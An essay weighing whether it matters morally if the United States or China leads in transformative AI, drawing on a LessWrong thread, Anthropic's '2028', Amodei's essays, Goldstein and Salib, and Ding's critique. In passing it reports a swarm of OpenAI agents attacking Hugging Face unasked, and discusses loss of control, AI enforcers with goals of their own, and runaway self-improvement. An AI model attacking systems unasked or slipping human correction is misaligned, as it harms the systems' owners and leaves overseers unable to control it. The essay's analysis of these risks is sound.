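# Political systems, moral values and the question of which country leads in transformative AI

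## The question and the three claims behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies closest to building it are American, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. Politicians, AI developers and philosophers therefore argue about whether it matters morally, not just strategically, which country builds it first.

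Suppose an AI system can do most of the work of a country's scientists, officials and military planners, faster and more cheaply than they can. In one future, the US government, or an American company under American law, controls that system. In another, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) does. In a third, several states run it together and each can block the others. Would a person born thirty years later in Lagos or Lima have a better or worse life depending on who controlled the system?

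*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a citizen of neither country, asks nearly the same thing ("USG" is the US government). The writer complains that people who want America to win take its superiority for granted, and wonders what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. The replies are opinion, not research, but they show how people argue about this.

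Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at that work. The controller of an AI system is the person, company, party or government whose instructions it ultimately follows. This isn't necessarily the government of the country where the system's engineers live.

### What the case for one country needs

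Anyone who holds that a particular country should lead, because of the values it would bring to the future, has to believe three things:

1. Carry-over: the values of those who first control such AI pass into the future that the AI helps to build.
2. Difference: political systems differ in the moral outcomes they produce.
3. Lasting influence: a country's lead in AI turns into power that outlives the lead.

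The claims work like factors in a multiplication. Let *d* be how much better the world would go under one country's values than under the other's, *c* the fraction of that difference that survives into the long-run future, and *p* the probability that being first gives a country lasting influence. The moral stake in who leads is then roughly *c* × *p* × *d*. If any factor is zero, so is the stake. If *c* and *p* are each one half (invented figures), only a quarter of the difference counts. The formula is crude because *c* and *p* tend to rise together, since a controller who holds power for a century also has more time to entrench its values. *d* can also be negative, in which case it would be better for the other country to lead.

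Carry-over fails most obviously if developers fail badly at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The result is loss of control, in which AI systems act on goals of their own and humans can no longer correct them. It then makes no difference which country built the systems, because nobody controls them. One commenter under the LessWrong post, who otherwise argues forcefully for the American side, concedes this. Carry-over can also fail without any disaster if later generations drop the first controllers' beliefs, as most countries have dropped the convictions their rulers held in 1700. Lock-in, in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time, would prevent that.

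Someone who denies the difference claim can grant all of this. She may think that one of the two governments will dominate the next thousand years and impose its values, yet not care which one, because she expects any leadership with that much power over foreigners to behave about equally well or badly. She can also accept that the two countries differ today, since her claim is about what each would do with a kind of power that neither has ever had. The LessWrong poster is close to this view and finds it far from obvious that an outsider should support either side.

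The remaining claim is that leading brings lasting influence. If Chinese developers reach the same level half a year after American ones, and nothing irreversible happens in between, the world ends up with two controllers and coming first has made very little difference. Another commenter under the post observes that people almost never face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI six to twelve months after the United States and China reaching it three to six months after. A person who accepts both of the other claims could still conclude that this choice matters little. She would be wrong only if the leader could use the extra months to do something that the follower could not undo.

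One argument for preferring a country does not depend on the difference claim. A commenter in the same thread says that before asking what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, we should ask whether the country's laboratories are likely to produce one. Even if the two governments had identical values, the country with more careful engineers would be the better leader. He thinks this favours the United States, and lists what he cannot find in China: independent testing organisations, published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and employees who resign in protest. A reply cites a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which describes a Chinese discussion of AI safety that sometimes extends to the risk of human extinction.

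There is firmer evidence on the narrower question of how easily users can misuse today's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined a leading Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and it never refused to help develop working software exploits. These results are weak evidence about who would succeed in aligning a superintelligence.

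### Four things people mean by a country's values

"Chinese values" and "American values" can refer to a government's official ideology, its institutions, its population's moral attitudes, or its leaders' personal aims. Most of the examples below come up in the LessWrong thread, where participants constantly switch between these meanings.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official ideology | "Common prosperity", the party's declared aim of reducing inequality | Inalienable individual rights, as the founding documents proclaim them |
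| Institutions | A ruling party that censors the press and faces no competitive national elections | Courts, a free press, and elections that can replace a president after four years |
| Attitudes of the population | Surprise that a government might put anything ahead of its own nation | A widespread habit of giving to charity |
| Aims of leaders | Xi Jinping's hostility to what he calls "welfarism" | Donald Trump's "America First" |

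The entries for attitudes have the weakest support. The Chinese entry is based on one commenter's conversations, which he calls limited, and the American entry on another commenter's affection for their own country. Establishing either would require surveys.

The four can support opposite conclusions about the same country. One participant expects the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States would, because the party keeps capitalists under control, whereas American productivity has grown for fifty years while workers' wages stagnated. This argument rests mainly on ideology, with some support from institutions. Another participant responds by discussing the leader, and grants that Xi seems to believe in parts of the socialist programme and has campaigned against corruption and extreme poverty. But, this participant says, Xi objects to giving health care and pensions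 to people he thinks they would make lazy, and in a downturn he prefers funding strategic industries to supporting household spending. Both participants may be right, since they are describing different things.

The disagreement over Trump is similar. One commenter treats his election as an accident of a bad voting system, which tells us little about the decency of the median American. Another thinks that a candidate who wins more votes than his opponent must reflect something deeper in the culture. Trump won 49.8% of the vote in 2024, as a third participant points out. The first two agree about Trump himself but disagree about whether a leader's aims reveal his population's attitudes. People make the same inference about China when they conclude from the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang that Chinese people would build a cruel future. The detentions are strong evidence about the party's institutions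 and leaders, but they provide very little evidence of what a billion citizens, who had no vote on the matter, think is right.

Which of the four matters most depends on who controls the system. If one man controls it, his aims matter a great deal and the constitution he swore to uphold may hardly matter. If the controller is a government that courts and voters can still restrain, institutions matter more. The controller could also be a company, and then the relevant leader would be someone like Sam Altman of OpenAI, who is unelected and has long supported a universal basic income. The strongest reply on the American side of the thread relies on institutions. Its writer thinks poorly of Trump's character but expects elections to give the country several chances to change direction before anything becomes permanent, and doubts that China will get the same chances.

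### How far Chinese developers trail American ones

Whether a lead turns into lasting influence depends partly on its length. As of late 2026, the best estimate is about half a year.

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Those data stop at the end of 2025, but later estimates fall in the same range. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, to be roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models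 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives nearly the same figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, though only for cyber skills.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a very different estimate, by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, that the top Chinese models lag by 3 per cent, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. Lea compared scores on one set of tests, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model had 81.1 and Anthropic's had 83.4. A percentage gap like this shrinks whenever both models near the top of the scale, as CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 illustrate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a harder test where a model has to rewrite working programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s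 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites another composite index, on which the leading American model had 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47.

The gap may soon widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot AI fears that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The sources blame a US rule of 19 November that restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad, and better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months, but it bases this forecast partly on Epoch's figure for cyber skills,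 which it treats as if it covered all skills.

These delays also show that the gap depends partly on the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If American companies slowed down, the American-derived part might slow down too, so we cannot infer from today's gap how quickly China would catch up with a rival that had paused. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power, and Chinese developers keep up only with American help.

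Nobody seems to know how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer beyond "more". Without an answer, we can't tell from a six-month lead whether the claim about lasting influence is true. Six months' head start in steam engines would have been worth very little, but the same lead with a system that speeds up its own improvement might be worth a great deal. That is a guess, because nobody has yet observed such a system.

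### Four positions

People who think that democracies should lead accept all three claims and rank liberal democracies (states with competitive elections, individual rights, independent courts and a free press) above China. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as wanting their lead over autocracies to be "as large as possible". People who think it matters less which country leads reject at least one of the claims, or give it so little weight that the risks of a race outweigh the remaining reasons to care who leads. Defenders of central direction or of Chinese political traditions agree that political systems differ, but see merits in China's, such as a state strong enough to overrule its richest companies. Some people accept all three claims and conclude that no single state's values should decide, because no government should settle such a large and permanent outcome for everyone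 else.

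## The case that democracies should lead

People who want democracies to be the first to build transformative AI make two separate arguments. The first, about power, is that an authoritarian government with such AI could repress its own citizens far more thoroughly than any government has so far, and might come to dominate other countries too. The second, about moral progress, is that even if life under that government were comfortable, its subjects would have little chance to challenge official ideas about what is good, and the world would miss most of what it could have become. A person can accept either argument and reject the other, because the first is about avoiding a terrible future and the second is about not settling for a mediocre one.

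### The argument from power

The most complete recent version of this case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026. *2028* starts from the fact that dictators who want to watch and punish millions of people have always needed police officers and informers, who are expensive and sometimes refuse orders. Powerful AI may remove the need for them. Anthropic worries most about China, because it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier. The CCP already uses AI to censor speech, and in Xinjiang its security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. The CCP also exports this technology to autocrats elsewhere.

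So far this shows only that AI is dangerous in the CCP's hands. To show that it also matters who builds the most advanced AI first, Anthropic claims that the political system that produces it shapes the rules and norms for using it, and that those norms help determine whose interests it serves. Anthropic also gives a military reason, which is that a government can deploy a new AI capability in weeks rather than years. Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which finds weaknesses in software and combines them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt companies and governments on both sides to skip precautions.

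The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules, and their advantage deters aggression. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Chinese firms and ministries adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic wants the US government to close loopholes in its chip export controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

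In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes more specifically what a government could do with such AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. A government that controlled them could run a drone army large enough to follow every citizen. It could search all communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. It could give each person an AI agent that learns about them over years and gradually changes their opinions. The AI could also advise on strategy, which would make the government better at all of this and at diplomacy and war.

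Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears, ahead of democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He bases this on China's institutions rather than the attitudes of its population. He argues that China combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He thinks Chinese citizens are the most likely victims.

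Amodei also argues that nuclear deterrence and other defences may not be enough to stop a country with powerful AI. Its AI might locate a nuclear-armed country's submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and surveillance and propaganda might subdue that country without ever giving it a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. Other countries could build defences, such as drones to fight drones, but he thinks only a country with comparable AI could keep up, and there may be no such country. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage may grow until nobody can catch up.

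This idea is older than either text. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, cites it for the claim that short winner-take-all races may permanently decide who controls the future. A lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

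### What Amodei changed in September

Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would build better AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that this has started and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer as a result. He is also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

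In January, Amodei argued that democracies should lead so that an autocracy would not be the first to reach self-improving AI. In September he kept that argument and added that a lead would give democracies time to spend on safety. He has also become more open to diplomacy. In January he called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception.

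Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, but American developers are only about half a year ahead. If they delayed by a year while Chinese developers continued at their present speed, China would end up about six months ahead. Chinese progress might also slow, since part of it derives from American models, or tighter chip controls might lengthen the American lead beforehand. Amodei believes that coordinated pacing need not end the American lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he also accepts that the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

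China seems unlikely to cooperate on these terms. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call a country a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

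### Testing the power argument

Anthropic would profit if governments took its advice. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation stops them from copying its models, and official promotion of American AI helps it sell abroad. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

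Some evidence points the other way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal from June under which outside experts would have to test the most capable models and a government agency could block dangerous ones. The rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. They would therefore bind Anthropic, but also its largest American rivals, which makes the sacrifice smaller. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason not to accept any step of it on the company's word. The claim that China is short of chips is well supported, since 80,000 Hours also finds a very large American advantage in computing power.

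The claim that better models would lead to domination is much weaker. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when a country's strength also depends on factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, we should assume that the United States will still control it.

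Amodei would presumably reply that the advantage won't stay marginal. If self-improvement gave the leader a runaway advantage, the gap between American and Chinese models should keep growing. Estimates so far don't show it growing, and people who expect it to grow soon mainly cite American restrictions as the reason. This is weak evidence against a runaway advantage, because by Amodei's account the rapid self-improvement began only this summer.

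Mythos Preview shows how much a lead of a few months has mattered so far. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April, and says that Mozilla then fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government could have exploited those bugs instead. That is a serious advantage, but it falls far short of the power to dominate the world. The power argument is therefore best understood as a case for insurance against a runaway advantage. Nobody can rule one out, and even a one-in-ten chance would be a good reason to care who gets it.

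A different problem with Anthropic's claim about norms is that the company concedes China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. In its second scenario, American laboratories are still first, but China gains influence over much of the world economy. If that can happen, norms depend at least as much on whose AI people use as on who invented it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has made a similar point about earlier industrial revolutions.

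Finally, an American lead does little for Chinese citizens, whom Amodei considers the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to watch its own citizens, and if China is two years behind, its leaders get the same tools two years later. Amodei partly concedes this when he warns that several rival powers, unable to defeat one another, could each repress their own population indefinitely. To protect Chinese citizens, the United States would have to keep powerful AI out of the CCP's hands permanently or force it to behave differently. Amodei does hope for a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. But that is far more ambitious than staying ahead, and it might provoke the war that the lead was supposed to deter, because a government that expects permanent subordination has a reason to fight while it still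 has a chance.

### The argument from moral progress

Some longtermists, who judge present choices mainly by their effects on the very distant future, expect much less misery under the CCP but still want democracies to lead. They assume that what matters is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, and they think the usual complaints about the CCP are much weaker on that assumption. Someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake can conclude much more directly that democracies should lead.

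The complaint about political repression is an example. Governments censor and imprison people largely because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made a revolt impossible, and everyone knew it, the leadership might tolerate protests and rude jokes, since small drones could stop anyone who turned violent. Another complaint is that central planning makes countries poor, but a superintelligent planner might do about as well as a market and would probably avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward. The persecution of minorities would affect only a tiny share of the trillions of people who might one day live, because most of them would be culturally Han Chinese. This is the least attractive part of the reasoning, since the success of the persecution would be one cause of that majority.

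Average welfare might then be fairly high. Even longtermists who say this are unsure about it, because entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, and freedom of speech is worth less when it can't change anything. Amodei thinks that a government which no longer depends on human enforcers will become more repressive, whereas these longtermists think it may become less so because it has nothing left to fear. History doesn't settle the question, because no past regime has been that secure.

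Life under the CCP might be decent, but today's moral beliefs are probably wrong in ways that nobody has noticed yet, and democracies are more likely to correct them. Over the past few centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and each new view seemed strange to most people at first. The best possible future may depend on several more such changes, for example in how people treat digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own, if such things are possible). A society in which people can argue for strange views is more likely to make those changes than one in which a few leaders decide what is true. Someone who doesn't believe in moral truth can also accept this argument, if she thinks open discussion leads to values that most people would prefer on reflection.

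A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Let *s* be the value of a comfortable future without moral progress, as a fraction of the best possible future. Let *q* be the chance that a world led by democracies reaches the best future, and *r* the chance that a world led by the CCP does. Suppose that either world ends up at *s* if it fails. The difference *d* between them is then

*d* = (*q* − *r*)(1 − *s*).

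With the invented values *s* = 0.05, *q* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.02, *d* is 0.076, or 7.6% of the best possible future. If life under the CCP were twice as good, so that *s* = 0.10, *d* would fall only to 0.072. Proponents can therefore be generous about welfare under the CCP. But if *q* were 0.03 instead of 0.10, *d* would drop to less than 0.01, so their case depends mainly on how much more likely democracies are to make moral progress.

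The evidence for that is thin. Proponents mostly offer impressions that new moral ideas have tended to start in the West and that concern for animals and future generations is more common there. But many people in Western countries believe that some sinners deserve eternal punishment, and the United States has factory farms too. The argument also depends on Western pluralism surviving the arrival of AGI. It might not survive if, for example, groups with extreme beliefs used AI to set up self-sufficient communities closed to outside criticism.

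Taiwan is better evidence. It shares much of China's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions and is considerably more liberal and pluralistic. This suggests that the obstacle is the CCP's system of government, not Chinese culture. But Taiwan is a single case, and if the system of government is the obstacle, political reform in Beijing could remove it, so the argument depends on the CCP's rule lasting.

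### Five arguments for democracy

In the longtermist argument, democracy is valuable mainly as a way to discover moral truths. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, defend democracy on broader grounds. They check whether five standard arguments for it from political theory would still work in a world with advanced AI.

The argument about collective knowledge is the weakest. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote between two options is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect new technology to make individual predictions very accurate, in which case voting would improve accuracy little. If each voter were right 99% of the time, a majority of three would be right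 99.97% of the time. The theorem also requires voters to make mistakes independently, which millions of people consulting the same AI system would not do.

Public goods are things that many people can use at once, such as roads and scientific discoveries. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in power, to explain why democracies provide more public goods. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs. If a leader has a billion dollars to spend on staying in power and her winning coalition has a thousand members, she can give each of them a million dollars. If it has five million members, each would get only $200, and she would do better to spend the money on something that benefits them all. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change, but the power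 argument may be one. If AI can replace soldiers, police officers and civil servants, a leader who wants to ignore an election needs fewer people on her side, so her winning coalition becomes smaller in practice, whatever the constitution requires.

The argument about credible commitment comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When a rich elite rules and the poor threaten to revolt, the elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it will be tempted to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because the majority then sets taxes and the elite can't easily take the vote away again. If AI made revolts hopeless, the elite would have no reason to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, and that the AI systems that enforce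 the government's will may have goals of their own and demand a share. The second reply works only if alignment partly fails, because systems that faithfully obeyed the elite would not bargain with it.

The argument from error correction looks stronger. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy would be best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will become more valuable, since nobody knows which policies will work in a radically new world, and since a dictator with a greatly extended lifespan could keep a bad policy in place for centuries. Elections would help with any mistake that leaves the voters in charge, but they can't reverse a mistake such as loss of control over AI.

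Compromise should become more valuable too. The future may contain enhanced humans and many kinds of AI systems, which would disagree more widely than people do now and have more destructive ways to fight. Democracies let such groups share power through votes and negotiation, while rights protect the losers. But AI systems would be hard to include as voters. They are easy to copy, so if each had one vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could run enough copies to win an election. Goldstein and Salib propose constitutional limits, such as a cap on the share of votes that AI systems can hold.

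They also think that public debate can improve people's values, because anyone who wants to win others over has to listen to them and may change her own mind. They acknowledge that this works only if debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones. But they don't think their case depends on moral progress. Markets and elections can serve people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so a future with mediocre values could still be very good. The longtermists described above deny this, and the disagreement depends on what makes a life go well. Good institutions may be enough if a good life means getting what one wants, but if people can be wrong about what is good for them, a well-run democracy could satisfy everyone's wants and still miss most of what matters.

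None of this shows on its own that a democracy should be first. Goldstein and Salib supply part of the missing argument. If AGI emerges in liberal democracies, they see no obvious path from there to a single institution that dominates everything, because elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent one. But these safeguards restrain how a government treats its own citizens. Goldstein and Salib imagine a far future in which many worlds govern themselves in a loose federation, whereas Amodei hopes for a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain everyone else. A woman in Lagos would benefit from that coalition's scientific discoveries, and perhaps from its journalists and courts. But she isn't part of any American leader's selectorate, and she couldn't vote the coalition out if it treated her country badly.

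## The case that the leading country matters less than claimed

The doubters have in mind people like the woman in Lagos. Few of the doubters admire the CCP, and several say they would slightly prefer an American lead. But they think the difference between an American and a Chinese lead is smaller, or much less certain, than people assume when they use it to justify a race.

### The burden of proof

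*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a non-citizen in April 2025, also asks what it would mean to align an AGI with "Democracy" or "Confucianism". A democratic AI could be one that gives everyone's preferences equal weight, as some commenters hope, or one that obeys whoever won the last American election. A Nigerian would count only under the first definition, but the second is much closer to what the US government might build.

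One commenter wants people to stop using phrases like "AGI with Western values" until they can define them and say for whom a Chinese AGI would be worse. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that it would be. That is a fair rule for a debate, but an official deciding whether to sell chips to China can't wait for proof and has to act on a best guess. A lack of good arguments for one side is also no reason to think that the two are equal.

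Some commenters did offer arguments. One is that the world would learn less about reckless decisions or narrow escapes in China, because the state controls the media, as it did when it suppressed information about the origins of COVID. Someone replies that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are. That is true of research, but employees can also talk. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, points out that an alarmed American engineer can go to the public, whereas a Chinese one would have to warn the party privately and hope that it listened. (Its author also thinks that the party, which fears any rival to its power, might stop a dangerous project sooner.)

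Another argument for preferring a US lead is that the country's courts, journalists and voters could stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. A sceptic answers that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower those institutions, so American control might not remain democratic.

Elections are the remaining reason to think it matters which country leads. One commenter expects that if AGI ruined ordinary people's economic position, voters would turn America into something like a socialist state that pays lip service to capitalism, just as China after Mao became more capitalist while still professing Maoism. But voters would have no chance to correct course if everything important happened within one presidential term. A Nigerian can't vote in American elections anyway, and she has a more direct interest in transparency, since an accident with a superintelligence could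 kill her too.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, written by a non-American, still favours an American lead, partly for a reason unrelated to values. Because the United States is already ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrower than an American one and so leave less time for safety work. This reasoning would favour whichever country was ahead, whatever its political system.

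A further participant in the 2025 thread asks how much safer an American lead would be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the United States leads and 22% if China does (the commenter's illustrative figures), and that the United States has an 80% chance of leading without any special effort. The overall risk is then

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 22% = 16.4%.

An all-out effort that guaranteed an American lead would reduce the overall risk to 15%. But if the haste raised the American risk from 15% to 17%, the effort would make the world more dangerous. So even someone who is sure that America would be safer needs to know how much safer before supporting a race.

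### Repression at home and aggression abroad

Amodei fears the CCP partly because it is autocratic. Critics reply that autocracy describes how a government treats its own citizens, and that foreigners have more reason to care whether a government attacks other countries. The United States has the worse recent record by that test. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the United States has since fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and several other distant countries.

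Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, says that people who want America to win the race conflate three fears: that China will overthrow the US government, that other countries will copy a richer and more prestigious China, and that AI will make the CCP impossible to overthrow. Panickssery thinks most of them mean the first, and finds little support for it. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China spends 1.7% of its GDP on defence, half the American share. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has settled almost all its border disputes in central and southeast Asia peacefully, often taking the smaller part of the territory.

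Some of his history is too generous to China. He says China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, but a Ming fleet fought in Sri Lanka around 1411 and captured a king. He also says it has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, but Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma. China's military budget is 1.7% of its GDP, but it is still the second largest in the world.

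*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) offers more systematic evidence, drawn from 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. It concludes that China is a status quo power that worries mainly about the stability of its regime, and that its aims abroad are limited to borders, sovereignty and trade. However, public statements are an imperfect guide to what a government would do with more power. The article also provoked a published exchange with Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026). One objection, in ChinaMed (2026), is that even if Beijing's goals haven't changed, it has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, as clashes with its neighbours show. Limited aims can also be dangerous, because Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and might start a war there even if it cared only about sovereignty.

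The second fear, of influence without conquest, has better support. According to the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025*, China inserts CCP principles into the documents of international institutions and places its officials in leadership positions there.

All this evidence comes from a period when China could not have conquered the world even if it had wanted to. Panickssery admits this is a problem. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent, only to find Americans dismantling his empire soon afterwards. A commenter goes further, saying that China obviously would take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence and could do so safely and with little effort.

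The commenter may be right, but this helps the case for America less than it seems to. If almost any government would take over the world once that became easy and safe, so would the American one. The question is then how each government would treat the people it ruled. A government that rules the whole world has no foreigners left, so its record at home matters to everybody, and the CCP's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong counts heavily against it. The distinction between repression and aggression, which is useful today, therefore matters much less if somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage. The American record is harder to interpret. Citizens have strong rights, but the government set up the prison at Guantánamo Bay, which one participant in the LessWrong thread brings up, to hold foreigners beyond the reach of ordinary courts. Nobody knows whether America would govern the rest of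 the world the way it treats its citizens or the way it treated those prisoners.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to conquer the world. A commenter in the thread counts this restraint in America's favour, and it deserves some weight. But it is only a partial precedent, because the United States had few bombs at first and would have suffered heavy losses in a war with the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might create a much stronger temptation.

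Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses the same four years to argue that no lead in AI will last. It says that AI development has no finish line, that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and that the gap between American and Chinese models has already shrunk to two or three months, though most tests suggest half a year. A larger problem with this argument is that rivals could copy an AGI only if the leader let them, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a more careful lesson from nuclear history. It argues that getting the bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. Whether AI resembles the first case depends on whether it becomes a far more powerful weapon than nuclear bombs,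 and on how close the United States and China are to an existential struggle.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

About two weeks after Anthropic published *2028*, Jeffrey Ding answered it in his newsletter, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded:

1. *The next two years will decide the contest.* In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the date is 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that AGI is two years away.
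2. *Transformative AI will spread almost at once.* Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly by improving communication, transport and logistics.
3. *If Chinese models are as good as American ones, China will make better use of them.* Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding finds that China also lags in sharing technology and staff between industry and the military.
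4. *Either America leads or authoritarian AI prevails.* Ding thinks that several other futures are more likely than Anthropic's two.
5. *The CCP would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos.* Ding sees some truth in this, because Chinese rules may oblige companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But the rules are vague, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.
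6. *Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation.* He mostly attacks the messenger, which recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books, and warns that Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers.
7. *A close race makes developers careless.* He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at higher ones. He adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China on safety harder.

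The second assumption matters most for the question of who leads. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a six-month head start in building it is almost irrelevant. Chip controls also look worse, since they encourage China to build its own chip industry, and in ten years it might have one.

Ding disputes the fourth assumption, arguing that there is no purely American or purely Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. This shows that a model's country of origin need not determine how it behaves abroad. But this is possible only because Chinese companies let others download and modify their models, and a government with a superintelligence would be very unlikely to allow that.

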